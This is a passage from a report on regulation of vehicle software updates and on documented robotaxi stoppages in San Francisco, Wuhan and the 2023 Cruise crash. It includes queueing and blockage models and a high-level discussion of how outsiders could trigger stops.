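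UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a certified security management system before it can get approval to sell a model. The system must cover the model's development, production and years in use. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks and new vulnerabilities, and deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. The manufacturer must report the results of this monitoring at least once a year to the authority that approved the vehicle.

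UN Regulation 156 deals with software updates. Before releasing one, a manufacturer must identify which other systems depend on the software it is changing, and assess whether the update affects safety or anything that regulators approved. If it changes an approved function such as braking or steering, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval first. For updates sent by radio, the regulation adds conditions on the vehicle itself:

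- The vehicle must have enough power to complete the update and to recover if it fails.
- After a failed or interrupted update, it must restore the previous version or go into a safe state.
- If an update could affect safety, technical means must ensure that the vehicle is in a state where the update can run safely.
- If updating while driving may be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update has finished.

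Regulation 156 does not ban updates while a vehicle is moving. A manufacturer that wanted to install a small patch in a moving car, as Patchlings is designed to do, would have to show the approval authority that doing so was safe.

These rules might not have stopped the Jeep update. The condition on failed updates covers an installation that stops partway, but Jeep's software installed and then caused faults on the road. The earlier requirement to identify the systems that depend on the changed software might have caught the problem, though how well it works depends on the manufacturer's own analysis.

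China has its own mandatory standard for vehicle updates, GB 44496-2024. It has applied to newly approved models since 1 January 2026 and will extend to previously approved models in January 2028. Its technical requirements are close to those of Regulation 156, with some additions, such as a rule that an over-the-air update must not prevent people inside the car from unlocking the doors. Chinese regulators also control each release more closely. Under a February 2025 notice, manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before sending them out and may not use an update to hide a defect that calls for a recall.

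In the United States, a 2023 law, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, requires makers of new internet-capable medical devices to plan for vulnerabilities found after sale. They must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The law does not apply to devices approved before it took effect, such as the pacemakers of 2017.

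The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use is more specific. If a vulnerability poses an uncontrolled risk, the manufacturer should tell its customers and suggest interim protections within 30 days of learning of it, and have a validated fix ready to distribute within 60 days. A manufacturer that meets these and a few other conditions, including that the flaw has not caused any known serious harm, need not file the usual report on a correction. The 60-day deadline applies only to making the fix available. The patient and doctor decide when to install it, whereas under Regulation 156 the manufacturer also has to control the state of the vehicle during installation.

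### Security fixes outside the recall system

Of the three cases, only the pacemaker update fixed a security flaw. The Jeep and Waymo recalls dealt with ordinary software faults, so most of what we can learn about security patches from the public record is by analogy with other software updates.

US manufacturers must file a recall for a safety defect, but they can include a security fix in a routine update if they judge that the flaw does not endanger anyone. Nobody outside the company then knows how long the flaw existed or how many cars received the fix. One exception is Fiat Chrysler's recall of 1.4 million vehicles in 2015, after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile network. Manufacturers' annual reports under Regulation 155 might contain some of this information, but they go to the approval authorities, not the public.

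Recall records also do not measure how many attacks a patch prevented. If none occurs afterwards, the patch may have worked or nobody may have tried. The 3/n rule is unreliable for estimating the risk of attack because it assumes independent events with a constant probability. One person with a working method could attack many patients, and the risk can rise overnight when someone publishes a flaw. With no known harmful attack on 465,000 pacemakers, the rule puts the risk per device below one in 155,000. That is about a fifth of the chance that the update would disable the device, but the comparison is not enough to decide against updating.

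### Patching fast or validating first

The argument for patching quickly is that attackers can use a released fix to find the flaw, which leaves every unpatched vehicle more exposed than it was before the release.

Recall records offer more support to those who would validate updates before releasing them. AutoSoftToday counted 232 software recalls in 2025, of which 31 (13.4%) involved reworking an earlier fix. The count is rough, because the same analysis attributes 45 such reworks to Ford alone. In the largest group of failures, 42%, the fix missed the root cause, so those cars mostly kept their original fault. Another 18% were over-the-air updates that did not install properly or created new problems. One update to the Ford Mach-E's anti-lock brakes caused a loss of power brake assist.

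These figures come only from recalls, so they are a poor measure of how risky updates are in general. They include successful updates only when those updates were recall remedies.

A staged release is a compromise: the manufacturer sends the update to a small group first and waits. The chance of seeing a fault at least once in that group is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the share of updated vehicles in which the fault comes to the manufacturer's attention and n is the number of vehicles in the group. More than 200 complaints from 24,238 Jeeps is a share of about 0.8%. Had Jeep sent its update to 1% of those cars first, or 242, the chance of at least one complaint would have been about 87%, and the fault would have affected hundreds of cars at most. Automatic reports of processor resets would have raised it further.

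A staged release would have done little for the pacemakers. With a complete failure rate of 0.003%, the chance of seeing even one such failure in a first group of 1%, or 4,650 devices, is about 13%. Staged releases find common faults quickly, but only careful validation, or a clinic with backup equipment, protects against rare ones. Staged releases also leave the vehicles updated last open to attack for longer. A manufacturer may reasonably shorten the stages if it knows of an attack under way, but it has more reason to wait if nobody else has found the flaw.

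The choice is less stark if the manufacturer can reduce the danger before the fix is ready. Waymo restricted its cars in less than a day and Jeep restored the old software in about a day and a half, while the final remedy took weeks or months in both cases. A rollback does not help against a security flaw that the old version also contains. Restrictions can help even then, for example by switching off the radio service an attacker would use to get in, provided the vehicle can drive safely without it.

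## Case reports of robotaxis that stopped

Waymo chose when to pause its service in San Antonio, but robotaxis have also stopped in traffic unexpectedly. Three of these unexpected stops, none of them caused by an attack, are documented well enough to separate what triggered the stop, which rule the car followed, how people responded and what harm resulted.

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | Cruise, October 2023 |
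|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A power cut that darkened traffic lights | Reportedly, a lost link to Baidu's servers | A collision with a pedestrian |
| The car's rule | Wait for remote staff to confirm | Reportedly, stop in place | Pull over after a side impact |
| Human response | Slow answers, then a suspended service | Police helped some passengers | Remote staff connected after the car had moved off |
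| Harm | Blocked traffic and a delayed ambulance | Blocked roads, possibly collisions | Severe injuries |

### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, human staff respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for help from a distance, without steering it. For example, a Waymo car can request help getting around an obstacle, and a staff member may suggest a path, which the driving software can reject. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone responds.

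Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is 150 ms for the American centres and 250 ms for those in the Philippines. Waymo did not give a worst-case delay, although Markey had asked for one.

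The staff member also needs time to look at the scene and respond, so an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo therefore does not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions. As Lee and colleagues' result implies, its cars can wait for an answer only where waiting is safe.

Other companies' average one-way delays range from about 100 to 300 ms, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies in the report refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Tesla's staff can also drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 16 km/h.

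### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

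Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, but this caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and worked faster to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

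Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops. The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. City officials used the number at a public hearing on 2 March 2026, and some accounts of the hearing then confused stops with cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

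Sources also differ slightly on how many cars people had to move manually. SFCTA gives at least 63, including at least two that first responders moved. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders retrieved two. Those add up to 64, but Waymo's figure of "over 96%" allows at most 63, so KQED's two groups may overlap.

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reported, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked others, as Stanford CIS pointed out, so staff may have to move the cars in a particular order to clear a jam. That is difficult if the remote assistance system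 treats each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in queries from its cars about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the queries they send.

### Why the questions arrive together

On an ordinary day, cars send queries about mostly unrelated problems, such as a double-parked van or a closed lane, so the queries rarely all arrive at once. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to send a query within minutes.

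When remote staff are fully occupied, the average time a car waits for an answer is

R = N/X − Z

where N is the number of cars, X the number of answers the staff give per minute and Z the average time in minutes between a car receiving one answer and asking its next question. Suppose 829 cars each ask a new question 10 minutes after the last answer. If the staff can give 80 answers a minute, a car waits about 22 seconds and 29 cars are waiting at any moment. At 60 answers a minute, the wait is 3.8 minutes and 229 cars are waiting. A quarter less capacity therefore makes the wait about ten times as long.

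The total number of staff probably does not explain the San Francisco backlog. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 people could answer one question for each of the 7,000 crossings in about 33 minutes, and the crossings were spread over several hours. Perhaps answers took much longer than usual, or only some of the staff could give them, since Waymo sends each question only to people certified for that type. Transit experts quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* suggest that mobile networks were also failing. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. That information would have helped to test these explanations.

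The safety engineer Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Better management could have ended it sooner, but the cars' software also contributed by making them wait at an intersection for an answer that might not come.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Some were on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. The doors opened, but some passengers were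 afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

A more specific explanation appeared in July in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. It states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk rule that made them stop where they were. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger said customer service had told him the cause was a network fault. That fits the explanation but does little to confirm it. By early September, Baidu had resumed service in some suburbs without publishing a cause.

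Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Wuhan had more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars. A failure of the whole platform should have stopped every car on the road, so either only about a tenth of the fleet was driving or only some of the cars lost their connection. Whatever the stopped cars had in common, such as a server or a mobile network, determines how many cars an attacker could stop at once.

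The July article also reports several rear-end collisions, which the police statement does not mention. Both accounts could be true, since a collision need not injure anyone, but the collisions remain unconfirmed. One passenger used the emergency button to reach customer service within seconds and then left the car. Another reportedly spent almost two hours on an elevated road, unable to get help through the car, until police arrived.

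According to Waymo's letter, its cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, which is better than stopping in a traffic lane. But many of the cars in San Francisco still had a connection and were waiting for an answer, so a rule for lost contact might not have made them move.

### Cruise, 2 October 2023

One evening in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from reports that Cruise commissioned.

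| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

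According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to stay put or pull over based partly on where the car had been hit. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and, following its rule, pulled over. Koopman notes that the investigators found no hardware or software failure.

Remote staff would have had 0.05 seconds to stop the car from moving again after it hit the pedestrian, less than the delay on the link alone. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again. This would have helped the pedestrian, whereas waiting for approval in San Francisco blocked traffic. The case for staying still is much stronger when a car has just hit someone than when it is at a dark traffic light. Collisions are also rare, so requiring approval after each one would seldom overload the staff.

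The recall covered 950 driving systems, and Cruise had already deployed a corrected version to its supervised test cars when it filed. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would cover that distance in 2.5 to 25 weeks. Waymo states in its letter that its cars also pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from staff, which is safe only if the cars can tell when a person is trapped underneath.

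### Stops that outsiders can trigger

If a car stops whenever it is unsure, an attacker can deny service by making it unsure, without breaking into its computers.

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars in San Francisco. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. Videos show that the method worked on commercial robotaxis in ordinary streets, but not how often it worked. The method requires a person beside each car, which limits how many a small group can stop.

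Objects beside the road can have a similar effect. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied the planning software in Apollo and Autoware. They defined situations in which a car should keep driving, such as when an object is near its lane but not in the way. Their tool, PlanFuzz, then searched for object positions that made the planner stop or give up a manoeuvre anyway, and found nine previously unknown flaws. In one kind of attack, cardboard boxes at the roadside could make a car stop despite having room to pass. The researchers used simulation and recorded driving data, so their results do not show how a commercial robotaxi would react.

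An attacker could also imitate the triggers of the two large outages.

| Way to cause stops | Best evidence | Cars one action might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cone on the bonnet | Videos of real robotaxis | One |
| Objects beside the road | Simulation with open-source planners | Any passing car with the same flaw |
| Cutting the link to the operator | Wuhan, if the reported cause is right | About 100 |
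| Overloading remote assistance | The San Francisco power cut | Hundreds |

The evidence for the last two methods comes from accidental events. It shows how the cars reacted, but not how hard it would be for someone to cause the same conditions on purpose.

Waymo encrypts its connection to remote staff, and its cars can refuse unsafe suggestions, but neither measure prevents an attack that only delays the staff's answers, because the attacker sends the car nothing to refuse. The car's checks can also fail. The Markey report cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after receiving incorrect information from remote staff.

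A time limit on waiting would reduce the effect of an overloaded service. After, say, 30 seconds without an answer, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop or look for a place to pull over, using only its own sensors. However, it would sometimes proceed when a person would have told it to wait. Designers face a similar choice with false alarms from an attack detector.

Waymo's marking of blacked-out areas reduces the number of requests for confirmation, but it also means that one message affects many cars at once. An attacker who could forge that message might make cars cross junctions more decisively where the lights still work. The marking should therefore change only whether a car requests confirmation, and the car should still need the same sensor evidence before it crosses.

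### How many stopped cars block a city

*Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulated an attack that disables many cars at once and applied the results to Manhattan's street network. If about 20% of all cars stalled at random during rush hour, traffic across the city would freeze. If about 10% stalled, emergency vehicles could no longer get through quickly.

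The effect rises sharply because drivers can pass a stopped car as long as another lane is free. In a simplified model, the chance that stopped cars block every lane somewhere along a street is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ

where p is the chance that a stopped car occupies any given car-length of lane, n the number of lanes and m the length of the street in car-lengths. The table uses a street 30 car-lengths long.

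| Car-lengths with a stopped car | One lane blocked | Three lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 96% | 3% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 21% |

Doubling the share of stopped cars from 10% to 20% makes a three-lane street about seven times as likely to be blocked. The true risk is higher, because the model assumes that cars can weave through any gap.

A robotaxi fleet that makes up 2% of traffic could not reach the thresholds for Manhattan by itself, but a few badly placed cars can delay an ambulance long before the whole city comes to a standstill. The simulated cars stopped at random places, whereas robotaxis in San Francisco stopped at intersections, where one car can obstruct two streets. They also stopped during a power cut, when traffic was already heavy and ambulances and fire engines had more to do, and an attacker could choose such a moment.

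### Who may order a stop

A fleet operator can usually tell all its cars to stop taking passengers, pull over or return to the depot. City officials want more say in when it does this. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he called Waymo's chief executive during the San Francisco power cut and asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately, and that the company complied. The emergency dispatcher on hold could not reach anyone in charge.

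At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software. Waymo's representative said he could not commit to this in the meeting, and that the company had not suspended service sooner because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations. Lurie later asked the state for tighter rules, and a city supervisor began an inquiry into another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, KQED reported. The state, not the city, holds most of the power to regulate robotaxis.

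The case for letting public authorities order robotaxis to stop is that an operator loses money when it suspends service and may not know where ambulances need to go. But officials cannot see what each car is doing, so an order to halt immediately could leave cars on railway crossings or in front of fire stations. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves, so they did not all join the traffic at once.

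Each additional party that can send a stop command also gives attackers another login to steal. Suppose 500 police and fire departments each have a login, and each login has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 39%. If only the operator can send the command, there are fewer logins to protect, but an intruder at the operator could stop the whole fleet.

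The safest arrangement probably depends on the command. A forged order to avoid a few streets for an hour does limited damage, so it could be reasonable to let many agencies send such orders. An order that stops an entire fleet should need approval from two people, and the cars should respond by finding a suitable place to stop. If the driving software may be compromised, the command has to go to a trustworthy backup instead.

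### Rules on stopping

California law has long required that an autonomous vehicle be able to come to a complete stop if its driving system fails and no operator takes over. Since July 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, has also required companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also send an electronic notice to keep cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

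The state therefore lets officials make the request, but the company still controls the cars. The 53-minute wait in San Francisco would now break the rule on phone calls. Even if the company answers promptly, though, the car may not move. The city's deputy fire chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle, so firefighters have to do it.

China's draft rules focus on the vehicle. According to the July article on the Wuhan outage, drafters finished a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems in June 2026 and submitted it for approval. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle would have to carry out a reasonable response using its own systems rather than leave the problem to remote staff. The rule addresses the reported cause in Wuhan, and it would also cover a backlog like the one in San Francisco if regulators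 count a very late answer as a failure of remote assistance. Its effect depends largely on whether they accept stopping in a traffic lane as "reasonable".

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Cutting the power to a car on a motorway would not meet that description. But this requirement does not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. The EU's vehicle regulations cover these, and lawmakers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new ones.

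### What the reports leave out

Case reports show that a robotaxi can cause harm by stopping, and they describe how it happened. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because people film a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine but not one that stops briefly and prevents a crash. The companies also hold most of the records. Waymo released its count of stops only after a dispute, and Baidu has not published its findings.

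The reports also lack a comparison. Traffic in San Francisco was bad for human drivers too, so nobody can attribute all the congestion to Waymo. According to KQED, Waymo said its cars made the 7,000 crossings without incident. By the 3/n rule, that puts the incident rate below about one in 2,300 crossings, a limit far too loose to show whether asking for confirmation made the crossings safer.

A better measure would be how often an answer from remote staff changes what the car does. The confirmation adds delay and little protection if staff almost always approve the car's own plan, but removing it would be dangerous if they often correct the plan. Engineers could replay the corrected cases in a simulator to estimate how many would have ended in a collision. Markey asked Waymo for the share of sessions in which human input altered the driving plan, but the company declined, calling the data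 a trade secret.
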